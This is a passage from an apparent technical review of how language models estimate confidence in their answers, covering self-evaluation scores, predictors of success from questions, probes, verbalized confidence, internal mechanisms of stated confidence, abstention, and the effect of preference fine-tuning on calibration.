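Normalizing made a large difference in three cases. It raised AUROC for Gemma 3 4B from 0.520 to 0.775 on TriviaQA and from 0.516 to 0.819 on the version with documents, and for Qwen3 4B from 0.657 to 0.773 on GSM8K. In the other twelve combinations of model and self-evaluation task, AUROC changed by less than 0.02. The ratio requires the probabilities of both words, which some services don't return. *Operadic consistency* (2026) could compute it for only nine of twelve models, because the other three returned only the top token's probability.

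The scores were poorly calibrated because most were close to 0 or 1. Xie and colleagues sorted Qwen3 4B's TriviaQA answers by confidence into ten equal groups. In the lowest group, mean confidence was 0.000 and accuracy was 16.5%. Mean confidence rounded to 1.000 in each of the top six groups, while accuracy rose from 45% to 94% across them. Answers with higher scores were still more likely to be correct, but much of this ranking depended on differences that disappear when the scores are rounded to three decimals.

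In one application, the model first answers a TriviaQA question from memory, and the system retrieves documents only if the model's confidence is below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with retrieval only from 25.0% to 30.6%. Selective retrieval raised accuracy by 9 to 11 points, compared with almost 18 points when the system always retrieved.

### Training the self-evaluation score

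Xie and colleagues blame the jump on reinforcement learning. A simple case illustrates their argument. Suppose a model can't tell the answers in some group apart, and 70% of them are right. Let $q$ be the probability it gives to "Yes" for each of them. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict the correct verdict with the same penalty as pretraining, which is smallest here at $q = 0.7$. If training instead pays a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is

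$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,$$

which is largest at $q = 1$. The reward pushes even a slight majority towards certainty.

To test this, they trained three versions of Qwen3 4B on the same 35,000 examples, which included judgements of the model's own right and wrong answers. The first version used supervised fine-tuning. The second used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled responses to the same prompt. The third used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

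| Version of Qwen3 4B | Seven-task AUROC | Seven-task ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | TriviaQA ECE | GSM8K AUROC | GSM8K ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.806 | 0.163 | 0.829 | 0.255 | 0.773 | 0.069 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.879 | 0.034 | 0.908 | 0.050 | 0.897 | 0.030 |
| GRPO | 0.809 | 0.135 | 0.869 | 0.191 | 0.799 | 0.052 |
| DPO | 0.785 | 0.117 | 0.851 | 0.172 | 0.629 | 0.047 |

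Supervised fine-tuning clearly worked best. Xie and colleagues trained the model on its own correct solutions to preserve its style and accuracy. This raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 92.5% to 94.6%, while training on the solutions that come with GSM8K lowered it to 83.1%.

Xie and colleagues state in their abstract that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but their table supports a weaker claim. Both methods lowered ECE compared with the released model, and GRPO improved AUROC on both self-evaluation tasks shown. The clearest damage is the fall in AUROC on GSM8K after DPO. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, but that can't explain the result on TriviaQA, where accuracy barely changed. There, GRPO and DPO moved the jump in confidence closer to the point where half the answers are right. The released model had already been trained with reinforcement learning,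 so the experiment shows that supervised training can repair the score, but not how much reinforcement learning had harmed it.

The repaired score made the retrieval threshold usable. Between thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9, the share of questions for which the system retrieved documents now ranged from 1.6% to 83.5%. At 0.7, the system retrieved documents for 58% of questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain it would get by always retrieving.

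### Where self-evaluation breaks down

A second call is worth making only if it gives a better uncertainty signal than the token probabilities the user already has. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested this on five small open models. Each model scored the options of a multiple-choice question by likelihood, then judged its choice true or false. Phalod compared these judgments with the chosen option's share of probability among the options, computed from either each option's summed logprob or its average logprob per token.

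For Qwen2.5 7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.886, against 0.753 for the sum and 0.555 for the average. On TruthfulQA, which collects common misconceptions, P(True) reached only 0.667, against 0.742 for the sum. The sum sometimes selects a different option, so these AUROCs are not for exactly the same answers. The weaker result on TruthfulQA may be because a model that has learned a misconception will probably also judge it true. Phalod offers a similar explanation but points out that the two sets differ in other ways too. The prompt's wording also mattered more on TruthfulQA, where phrasing it as an audit raised the AUROC of Qwen2.5 1.5B from 0.548 to 0.620.

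DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, a model trained to reason, had an AUROC below 0.5 on both sets with the standard prompt. This is weak evidence about reasoning models in general, because Phalod's method did not let the model reason before choosing or judging an answer. The model also got only 28% of the ARC questions right, about what guessing would give.

Chat models have also done badly at judging their own answers to questions about tables. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, Voss (2026) asked models "Is your answer correct?" in a separate turn to get a self-assessed probability. Its AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.61 for three models on WikiTableQuestions. For five models on the harder TableBench, it ranged from 0.42 to 0.77. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest AUROC and tended to score its wrong answers higher than its right ones. Agreement among five samples had an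 AUROC of 0.81 to 0.85 on TableBench for the three models Voss tested that way. Most of these models date from 2024, and the earlier gpt-3.5-turbo had also given a weak self-assessment score.

A written verdict carries even less information than a probability. In *The Riddle of Reflection* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 39% of a set of Indian riddles, then answered Yes or No when asked whether each of its answers was right. It answered Yes for every correct answer and for more than 95% of the wrong ones. The probability of "Yes" might still have differed, for example 0.99 for the right answers and 0.6 for the wrong ones, but that difference would not be visible in the written answer.

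*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that seeing the reasoning behind an answer can also mislead a model about whether the answer is right. The pattern was similar whether the model judged its own answer immediately or acted as an outside judge, so the reasoning itself seems to be the cause. Similarly, an answer's token probabilities rise once the preceding text has argued for that answer.

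A small test on newer models went better. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash answer 99 trivia questions and then, in a second call, write the probability that the answer was right. They call this P(True), although a number the model writes is verbalized confidence. AUROC was 0.959 for Sonnet and 0.920 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's stated probabilities averaged 0.776, below its accuracy of 0.909. These figures are rough because Sonnet made only eight errors and DeepSeek nine. Short trivia questions may also be easier to check than questions about tables.

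### Predicting success from the question alone

P(IK) can be computed before the model has written anything. Its ideal value for a question $x$ is the share of the model's answers $y$ that would be correct:

$$P(\text{IK} \mid x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, \mathbf{1}[y \text{ is correct}]$$

Suppose a model is asked to name the third US president, and it answers Thomas Jefferson 60% of the time and James Monroe 40%. P(IK) should be 0.6 whichever answer it gives, while P(True) should be near 1 for Jefferson and near 0 for Monroe. P(True) therefore suits checking an answer or choosing among several, and P(IK) suits deciding whether to answer at all, look something up first, or send the question to a stronger model.

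Kadavath and colleagues computed P(IK) with a value head, a small extra layer that turns the network's internal state at a token into a single number. They fine-tuned the whole network along with the head, using only the head's output at the last token of the question.

The training targets for P(IK) came from sampling 30 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and grading them. If 20 were correct, the training set got 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The training loss on those copies is smallest when the P(IK) head outputs 2/3, so the head learns to predict the model's success rate. A high success rate doesn't always mean knowledge. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, suggested the example of naming a composite number between 1 and 100, where picking integers at random succeeds about three times in four.

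They also trained the model to express its confidence in words, by answering "With what confidence could you answer this question?" with 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. They hoped that adding a few examples to the prompt would greatly improve this version on new kinds of task. Early experiments showed no major gain, so they used the value head for the rest of the study, though they thought the verbal approach was worth trying again.

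The table gives results for the 52-billion-parameter model. AUROC here measures how well P(IK) separates questions the model usually gets right from the rest.

| Test set | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA | AUROC, trained on all but GSM8K | Brier, trained on TriviaQA | Brier, trained on all but GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
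| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

A head trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its high Brier score shows that its probabilities were poorly calibrated. On LAMBADA it gave low scores to everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 0.5. GSM8K is the fairest test of transfer because neither version was trained on it. More varied training raised AUROC there from 0.624 to 0.752, but it also turned underconfidence into overconfidence. Reading P(IK) as a probability therefore requires training the head on questions like the ones the model will be asked.

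### Self-knowledge or difficulty

P(IK) responded sensibly to information in the prompt, although it was trained only on questions without added context. The largest model's P(IK) was 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. On GSM8K, P(IK) rose as the prompt revealed more of a correct solution. Incorrect solutions raised it less, and hints for a different problem lowered it.

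A predictor could achieve much of this by learning which questions are hard for any model. To test whether P(IK) also reflects what a particular model knows, Kadavath and colleagues trained it on two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same design but different pretraining data. They then looked at trivia questions that only one of the two got right. A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. B's averages were 0.477 on the questions only B got right and 0.409 on those only A got right. P(IK) therefore contains some information about the individual model, though the difference was about six percentage points on questions chosen to reveal it.

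They also swapped the training data. Starting from B gave an AUROC of 0.872 for predicting B's successes, and starting from A gave 0.846. The starting model made no difference for predicting A's successes.

Later work uses one model to predict another's success. In *LLM Router*, Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026) train a small network on the internal activations of an open model as it processes a question. The network predicts which of several other models, which can include closed ones, will answer correctly. This works for choosing a model, but because the predictor uses only the open model's activations, it can't be directly measuring what a closed model knows.

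### Probes on newer models

Most recent P(IK)-style predictors leave the model unchanged. They take its activations $h$ after it has read the question and fit a linear probe, which in its logistic form is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

where training sets only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. This is much cheaper than fine-tuning the network, though it still requires access to the activations and a set of graded answers.

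Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used linear probes on three families of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on general trivia also predicted success on other sets of knowledge questions, and did better than asking the models to state their confidence in advance. The probes transferred poorly to questions that need mathematical reasoning, as the P(IK) head trained on trivia had in 2022. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trained a P(IK) classifier for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on ARC alone, and found some transfer to other tasks and levels of difficulty. The method uses the classifier to decide when to trust a strong model's own answers during training.

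Reasoning poses other difficulties besides transfer. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes directly on graded math problems, using the open model GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort. The probes were trained to predict whether the most common of five answers was correct. The baseline in the last column predicts success from the words of the question alone.

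| Reasoning effort | Accuracy | Linear probe AUROC | Question's words AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 |

More reasoning made the model more accurate but made its success harder to predict. At high effort, replacing the linear probe with a small neural network recovered most of the lost performance, with an AUROC of 0.76, so the activations still contained some information that the linear probe missed. But the same kind of network did much worse than the linear probe at predicting the model's exact success rate on competition problems. A long solution can also go wrong in ways that the question doesn't reveal, a difficulty that Nakkiran and colleagues' theory of calibration would predict.

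The competition problems came with difficulty ratings based on how students had done. Across the models tested on them, probes predicted these ratings with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, and the models' own success rates with 0.40 to 0.64. It is therefore easier to predict from the activations what people find hard than what the model will get wrong. The probes still predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the human ratings did.

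Even imperfect predictions can save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes to send each problem to one of several models before any had written an answer. On MATH, a set of competition-style problems, this matched the best single model's accuracy at up to 70% lower cost.

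## Confidence stated in words: how it is asked for and how the model produces it

Verbalized confidence depends partly on how it is asked for. The table shows the main forms, with invented replies to the question "Who was the third US president?"

| Form | What the prompt asks for | Example reply |
|---|---|---|
| One reply | An answer, then a confidence from 0 to 100 | Thomas Jefferson, 95 |
| Second turn | A confidence in the answer already given | 90 |
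| Before answering | The chance of answering correctly, without an answer | 90 |
| Several guesses | The likeliest answers, each with a probability | Thomas Jefferson 0.85, James Madison 0.10, John Adams 0.05 |
| Likelihood phrase | An answer and a phrase from a list | Thomas Jefferson, almost certain |
| Repeated prompts | The same request several times, often in different words | 95, 90 and 70, which average 85 |

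In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) ask the model to give, in one reply, an answer and then a whole number between two limits. They tell the model that the lower limit means no confidence and the upper limit means absolute certainty.

Asking for confidence in a second turn requires another call, but the request can't affect the answer because the model has already written it. This form is close to P(True), with a written number in place of a token probability. Asking before the model answers gives a verbal version of P(IK). Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, use that form and tell the model not to solve the problem. They credit Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) with the several-guesses form, which makes the model name alternatives and lets the user check whether the probabilities add up to more than 1.

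Confidence phrases need a rule that turns them into numbers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* uses ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and its prompt gives a numeric range for each. "Likely" means 0.6 to 0.7, and the analysis counts it as 0.65. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) uses seven phrases, from "very low" to "very high", and assigns them evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1.

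The rule for converting phrases to numbers affects calibration. Suppose a model picks the top phrase for every answer and is right 90% of the time. The seven-phrase scale converts that phrase to 1.0, for an ECE of 0.10, and the ten-phrase scale converts it to 0.95, for an ECE of 0.05. AUROC is 0.5 either way, because it depends only on the order of the phrases. Phrases and numbers otherwise seem to produce similar ratings. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared ten phrases with a scale of 1 to 10 and found strong agreement on all the ratings related to competence.

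The wording of a request alone can move a model's stated confidence across most of the scale. Miao and Ungar wrote ten notes to add to a request for confidence and tuned them in a pilot study with the base model Qwen2.5 7B. A note telling the model that it was extremely uncertain about its mathematical abilities was meant to produce confidences of 10% to 20%, compared with a target of 95% to 100% for the plain request.

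SteerConf, a method by Zhou and colleagues (2025), uses this sensitivity. It varies the prompt from cautious to confident and combines the resulting numbers. In Miao and Ungar's tests on MATH, SteerConf had a lower ECE than a plain request for confidence with Mistral 7B (0.243 against 0.351) and Qwen2.5 7B (0.195 against 0.360), but a much higher ECE with Llama 3.1 8B (0.463 against 0.149).

### Round numbers and the choice of scale

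In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023), Xiong and colleagues compared prompts and ways of sampling and combining several replies, using five models that included GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 Chat. The models were overconfident, and most of their stated confidences were multiples of five between 80% and 100%. Xiong and colleagues suggested that models may imitate how people talk about confidence. People probably write "95% sure" much more often than "83% sure", and pretraining would teach a model the same habit.

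Newer models still do this. Dai and Wang asked six of them to state their confidence from 0 to 100 on questions from MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA.

| Model | Most common value | Share of replies with that value | Share with the top three values | Different values used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 28 |
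| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3 235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 15 |

GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of the answers to which it gave a confidence of 95. Gemini was right on 78% of all answers and on 79% of those to which it gave 100, so a stated 100 carried almost no information about whether an answer was right.

That is hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 0.79 that Dai and Wang report for Gemini. In a single set of answers with these proportions, the many ties at 100 would keep AUROC below 0.58 even if the model had ranked all its other answers perfectly. The published figures are averages over three datasets, which may explain some of the difference.

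Dai and Wang then varied the confidence scale and scored each version by metacognitive efficiency, a measure from research on human judgment of how well high confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, adjusted for task difficulty. A value of 1 means confidence reflects all the available information. Every model, including a seventh they added for this test, had a higher efficiency on a scale of 0 to 20 than on 0 to 100. The gain ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5.2 (from 0.92 to 0.95) to 0.08 for Llama 3 8B (from 0.71 to 0.79). A scale of 0 to 5 gave the lowest efficiency for every model.

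Some of these differences may come from the measure itself, which counts a confidence as high only if it lies above a fixed point, either 90% or 95% of the way up the scale. On a scale of 0 to 5, only a 5 qualifies.

Raising the lower limit of the scale had a larger effect. An answer of 90 on a scale of 0 to 100 should become 96 on a scale of 60 to 100. Instead, the models' answers clustered near the top, and GPT-5.2's efficiency fell from 0.92 to 0.69.

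Unusual scale limits did not remove the preference for round numbers either. On a scale of 0 to 73, GPT-5.2 gave multiples of five 76.8% of the time, though only 15 of the 74 possible values are multiples of five. On a scale of 3 to 38, 8.6% to 21.2% of replies were clearly outside the limits, depending on the model. The stated number therefore depends partly on which numbers a model tends to write, regardless of the scale.

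### The model's own answer and the user's answer

Stated confidence also depends on whose answer the model appears to be judging. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave six open chat models an MMLU question together with one of its four options as the answer. The option appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. The experimenters supplied the options, so a model often had to judge an answer it would not have chosen.

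| How the model gave its confidence | Extra confidence in "own" answers, six open models | Extra confidence, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 11.2 points |
| Phrase | 26.8 points | 22.2 points |

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, would have had the opposite effect. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a sign that it was confident.

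Only one option per question is correct, so the confidences in the four options should add up to 100%. On average they totaled 198% to 315% for "own" answers, depending on how the model gave its confidence, and 135% to 243% for the user's answers.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend putting the model's answer into the user's message before asking for its confidence. On MMLU, this lowered ECE by 0.098 for P(True), 0.179 for percentages and 0.261 for phrases. Part of this gain comes from the test's design, in which three of every four options were wrong. The ideal average confidence was therefore 25%, so almost any change that lowered confidence would have improved ECE. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the same change could cause underconfidence.

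The recommendation also helped on GSM8K, which has no answer options, lowering ECE by 0.080 to 0.142. But the two prompts differ in wording ("your answer" versus "the answer") as well as in the position of the answer, and the wording may account for some of the effect.

If a model states more confidence in an answer just because the answer is presented as its own, the number may depend little on what the answer says. Seo, Lim and Kim (2026) argue this in *ADVICE*. They examined which parts of the text influence the stated number and, according to Miao and Ungar's summary, found that models are overconfident partly because the number doesn't depend on the answer. They propose fine-tuning to fix this. Three other 2026 studies examined models' internals to find out how they produce the number.

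### From the answer to the stated number

A language model keeps a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token in the text and updates it layer by layer. Within a layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens but not later ones.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied when a model forms its confidence in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* They gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question, the model's own earlier answer, a line break and then a request, ending in a colon, for a likelihood phrase. The model might work out its confidence at the colon by going back to the question and answer, or it might form its confidence while processing the answer and store it at the line break. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so any confidence signal at the line break must have formed without information from the request.

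To tell these apart, they used patching, which means damaging part of a computation and then restoring one piece of it. They took answers that the model had rated with high confidence and replaced the input for every answer token with an average from 100 other trials. Stated confidence fell to the lowest phrase. They then restored the original activation at a single token in a single layer:

- At the line break, this brought back part of the original confidence, with the largest effect at layer 25.
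- At the final colon, it brought back nearly all of it, but only after layer 30. A large effect was to be expected there, because the network computes its next word from that token.
- At the token just after the line break, it brought back almost nothing.

Confidence information was therefore present at the line break in earlier layers than at the colon. To check whether the line break simply held a copy of the answer, Kumaran and colleagues moved its activation from one question to another. Moving an activation from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, and the reverse raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had less effect. The text of the question and answer stayed the same, so the activation must carry some information about confidence itself.

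They traced the route by blocking attention between particular tokens. For this test they used a shorter prompt that asks for a digit from 0 to 9.

| Blocked connection | Replies that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| From the question and answer to the colon | About 10% | No clear effect |
| From the token after the line break to the colon (control) | About 10% | No clear effect |
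| From the line break to the colon | About 21% | 30 to 36 |
| From the answer to the line break | About 20% | 22 to 28 |

Information seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the colon, rather than directly from the question and answer to the colon. However, about four in five replies stayed the same even without the most important connection, so there must be other routes. With the original, longer prompt, blocking the path from the line break to the colon made no difference. Kumaran and colleagues think the information may have travelled through the more than one hundred tokens in between.

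The same token mattered in Qwen 2.5 7B, in the reasoning model Magistral Small, and in Gemma on math and MMLU questions. In Magistral, disrupting this token alone did not change the stated confidence, apparently because the written reasoning also carried the information.

### Information beyond the token probabilities

The signal at the line break could still be a summary of how likely the answer's tokens were. Kumaran and colleagues tested this with variance partitioning. This method uses regression to estimate how much of the variation in stated confidence across questions one set of measurements accounts for, and whether adding a second set accounts for more.

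Six measures based on the answer's logprobs accounted for 10% of the variation in stated confidence. The activation at the line break accounted for 38%, including a substantial amount that the logprobs could not explain. A separate comparison in the paper gives about 75% for the line break and 20% for the token just before the answer. The exact share is uncertain, but the stated confidence clearly reflects more than the token probabilities.

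Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. But the extra information may not make confidence more accurate. In this experiment, Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the answer's average logprob. Some of the additional variation could come from tendencies unrelated to correctness, such as giving higher ratings on certain topics.

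### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar trained two linear probes on model activations to compare the signal for stated confidence with a signal for accuracy. One probe predicted how often a model would answer a question correctly, using activations from a prompt that asked only for an answer. The other predicted stated confidence, using activations from a prompt that asked only for a rating. On new questions in Qwen2.5 7B, a base model, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy, and the confidence probe explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

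The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the space of activations. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For these probes, the cosine stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, so the probes' directions were about as similar as two random ones.

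Each signal might use several directions, and comparing only one from each could miss the overlap, so Miao and Ungar found ten directions for each signal. Removing the ten accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its explanatory power, and removing the ten confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72% to 96%. The model thus had usable information about its own accuracy that barely influenced the number it stated.

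Miao and Ungar found a less complete separation with another method. They subtracted the average activation for low-confidence cases from the average for high-confidence cases to get a confidence direction, and did the same for accuracy. With a prompt that asked only for a rating, the cosine between the two directions rose to 0.26 at layer 21. With a prompt that asked for a rating and a solution together, it fell as low as −0.63, so the direction of higher confidence pointed away from that of higher accuracy.

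They call this the reasoning contamination effect, but written reasoning can't have caused it. In the combined prompt, they ask for the rating before the solution, and they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The request to do both tasks seems to be enough to cause the effect.

The confidence direction controls the confidence a model states. Adding it to the activations of Mistral 7B raised average stated confidence on MATH from 64.7% to 99.0%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 23.1%. Directions found in base models also worked in the chat models made from them, lowering stated confidence in Llama 3.1 8B's chat version from 87.8% to 11.4%.

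Miao and Ungar used this to correct stated confidence. For each question, the accuracy probe supplies a target, and the system adjusts the model's activations until the stated number should match it. On MATH, this lowered ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. The improvement comes from the probe, which learned from graded answers. A user with access to the activations could skip the adjustment and report the probe's prediction.

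### Components that raise the number

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a network that make stated confidence too high. They studied two 3-billion-parameter chat models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. Each model answered a factual question and then, in a second turn, rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99.

For every wrong answer, Zhao and colleagues made a second version of the conversation in which the model's earlier reply contained the correct answer. They measured how strongly the model favored high numbers over low ones in each version, using the logits just before it wrote its rating. In many cases, the model was less confident in the correct answer, probably because it would not have given that answer itself. They selected the cases where confidence dropped sharply and searched for the connections responsible.

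About 3,000 of the 527,743 possible connections in Qwen were enough to reproduce more than 70% of the effect. Removing a set of that size from either model eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. The components that mattered most were in the middle and later layers. Eight of the ten most important components in Qwen on one dataset were also among the top ten on the other two.

Zhao and colleagues then replaced Qwen's wrong answers with other text to see whether correctness mattered. In one example, the question was about Henry Feilden's occupation, and the model had answered "architect". The last column gives the average change over all the selected questions.

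| Replacement | Example | Change in preference for high numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Correct answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated text of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

The model lost about as much confidence in a correct answer as in an absurd one. On these questions, its confidence depended on whether the answer was its own, and hardly at all on whether the answer was correct. This fits the claim by Seo and colleagues, but it does not show that stated confidence never reflects correctness. Zhao and colleagues had set aside the questions on which the correct answer raised confidence. When they searched those separately, the ten most important components were all different from those they had found on the other questions.

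Weakening the components that Zhao and colleagues had found made stated confidence much better calibrated. On PopQA, a set of questions about facts of varying popularity, ECE fell from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. The improvement was smaller on MMLU, where Qwen's ECE fell from 0.281 to 0.188. Both models had been far too confident, so lowering every stated confidence would also have reduced ECE, which doesn't measure whether correct answers received higher confidence than wrong ones. Fitting a simple curve to labeled examples gave a lower ECE than weakening the components in all four settings where they compared the two. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the source of the high stated confidence than about how to correct it.

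### Conflict or different stages

Most of these findings describe different stages in how the model produces a confidence rating. Kumaran and colleagues trace the confidence signal from the answer to the token where the model starts writing its rating. Zhao and colleagues study that token, where the network turns its information into a number. A bias towards high numbers at this point could cause overconfidence even if the signal stored after the answer were accurate. Miao and Ungar ask for a rating before the model answers, so their results can't rule out a signal that forms from the answer's tokens.

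The studies disagree more about how informative the stated number is. Kumaran and colleagues describe a sophisticated self-evaluation, while the other two papers describe a number largely detached from accuracy. Gemma's AUROC of 0.71 does not fully support either description, because its stated confidence contained information about correctness, but no more than the logprobs did. Model size may matter too, since Gemma has 27 billion parameters and the models in the other two studies have 3 to 8 billion. A direct test would apply all three analyses to the same model, with the same prompt and questions.

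### Which confidence predicts abstention

A model may use its confidence even when nobody asks for a number, for example to decide whether to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested this on 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The models first answered every question and then, in a separate call, rated each answer with one of ten phrases. Later they were given the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

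The table shows how well each kind of confidence from the first round predicted abstention in the second. The measure is a pseudo-R², where 0 means no predictive value and higher values mean better prediction. Every column also controls for the question's difficulty, its content and how easily a search finds related text. Token confidence here is the probability of the chosen option after temperature scaling.

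| Model | Controls only | With token confidence | With stated confidence | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.084 | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.207 |
| GPT-4o | 0.044 | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.215 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.034 | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.055 | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.155 |

Neither stated confidence nor token confidence was consistently better. Stated confidence was clearly better for Gemma and token confidence for DeepSeek, while the other two models showed little difference. In all four models, each measure added information to the other, even though stated confidence was poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of at most 0.60. Stated confidence can therefore predict what a model will do better than it predicts whether the model is right.

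Gemma's activations just before it answered predicted abstention better than both kinds of confidence combined. The information they added predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.77. A probe for correctness, trained on the same activations, added nothing, with an AUROC of 0.51. Hidden knowledge of which answers are wrong therefore does not seem to influence the decision to abstain.

*Causal Evidence* also changed Gemma's activations directly. Abstention fell from 66.5% at the lowest-confidence adjustment to 7.0% at the highest, which shows that the adjusted signal affects the decision. However, the experimenters built that signal from the difference between the probability of the best answer and the probability of the option to abstain, so it partly represents the choice to abstain and not only confidence in an answer.

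In a final test, the prompt told models to answer only if they were more than a given percentage confident, without stating their confidence. Models abstained more at higher thresholds, but they did not apply the thresholds literally. When its token confidence was 80%, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46%, compared with about 54% for Gemma and 67% for Qwen. The first version of the instruction had little effect on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The experimenters then tested 20 paraphrases. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%, and the experimenters used the one with the highest abstention rate.

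## What preference fine-tuning does to each signal

The best-known evidence that preference fine-tuning harms calibration is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), both covering the same subset of MMLU. OpenAI took the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the letters A, B, C and D on each question, grouped them by size, and plotted how often the options in each group were correct. The base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the match was much worse after post-training, which included RLHF. Lost knowledge probably doesn't explain the change, because the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI gave them.

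Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same problem a year earlier in RLHF models made from their own base models. Calibration looked very poor, but dividing the logits by 2.5 largely fixed it on three evaluations. Their explanation was that reinforcement learning tends to collapse a model's predictions towards the behavior that earns the most reward. This fit earlier tests for gender bias, in which RLHF models had scored about the same as a base model at a lower temperature. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort probabilities in ways that adjusting the temperature could not correct.

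Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) compared Llama 2 70B before and after RLHF in *Just Ask for Calibration*. RLHF generally raised the ECE of the model's token confidence and lowered the accuracy of the answers left after discarding the least confident ones, averaged over all cut-offs. Rescaling the confidence scores can't repair this drop in accuracy, because it comes from worse ranking of answers by confidence, lower overall accuracy, or both. The comparison was one reason they then tested stated confidence in chat models.

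### Open models at each training stage

The research institute Ai2 has released versions of Llama 3.1 8B from successive stages of fine-tuning. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, tested three of them on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. ECE was 14.9% after supervised fine-tuning. DPO raised it to 25.1%, and a final stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers left it almost unchanged at 25.2%. A related base model, Llama 3 8B, had an ECE of 9.5% on the same questions.

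Sampling frequency also becomes less reliable, because it comes from the same probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base version of Mistral 7B with versions after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits their theory, which covers supervised fine-tuning but not DPO.

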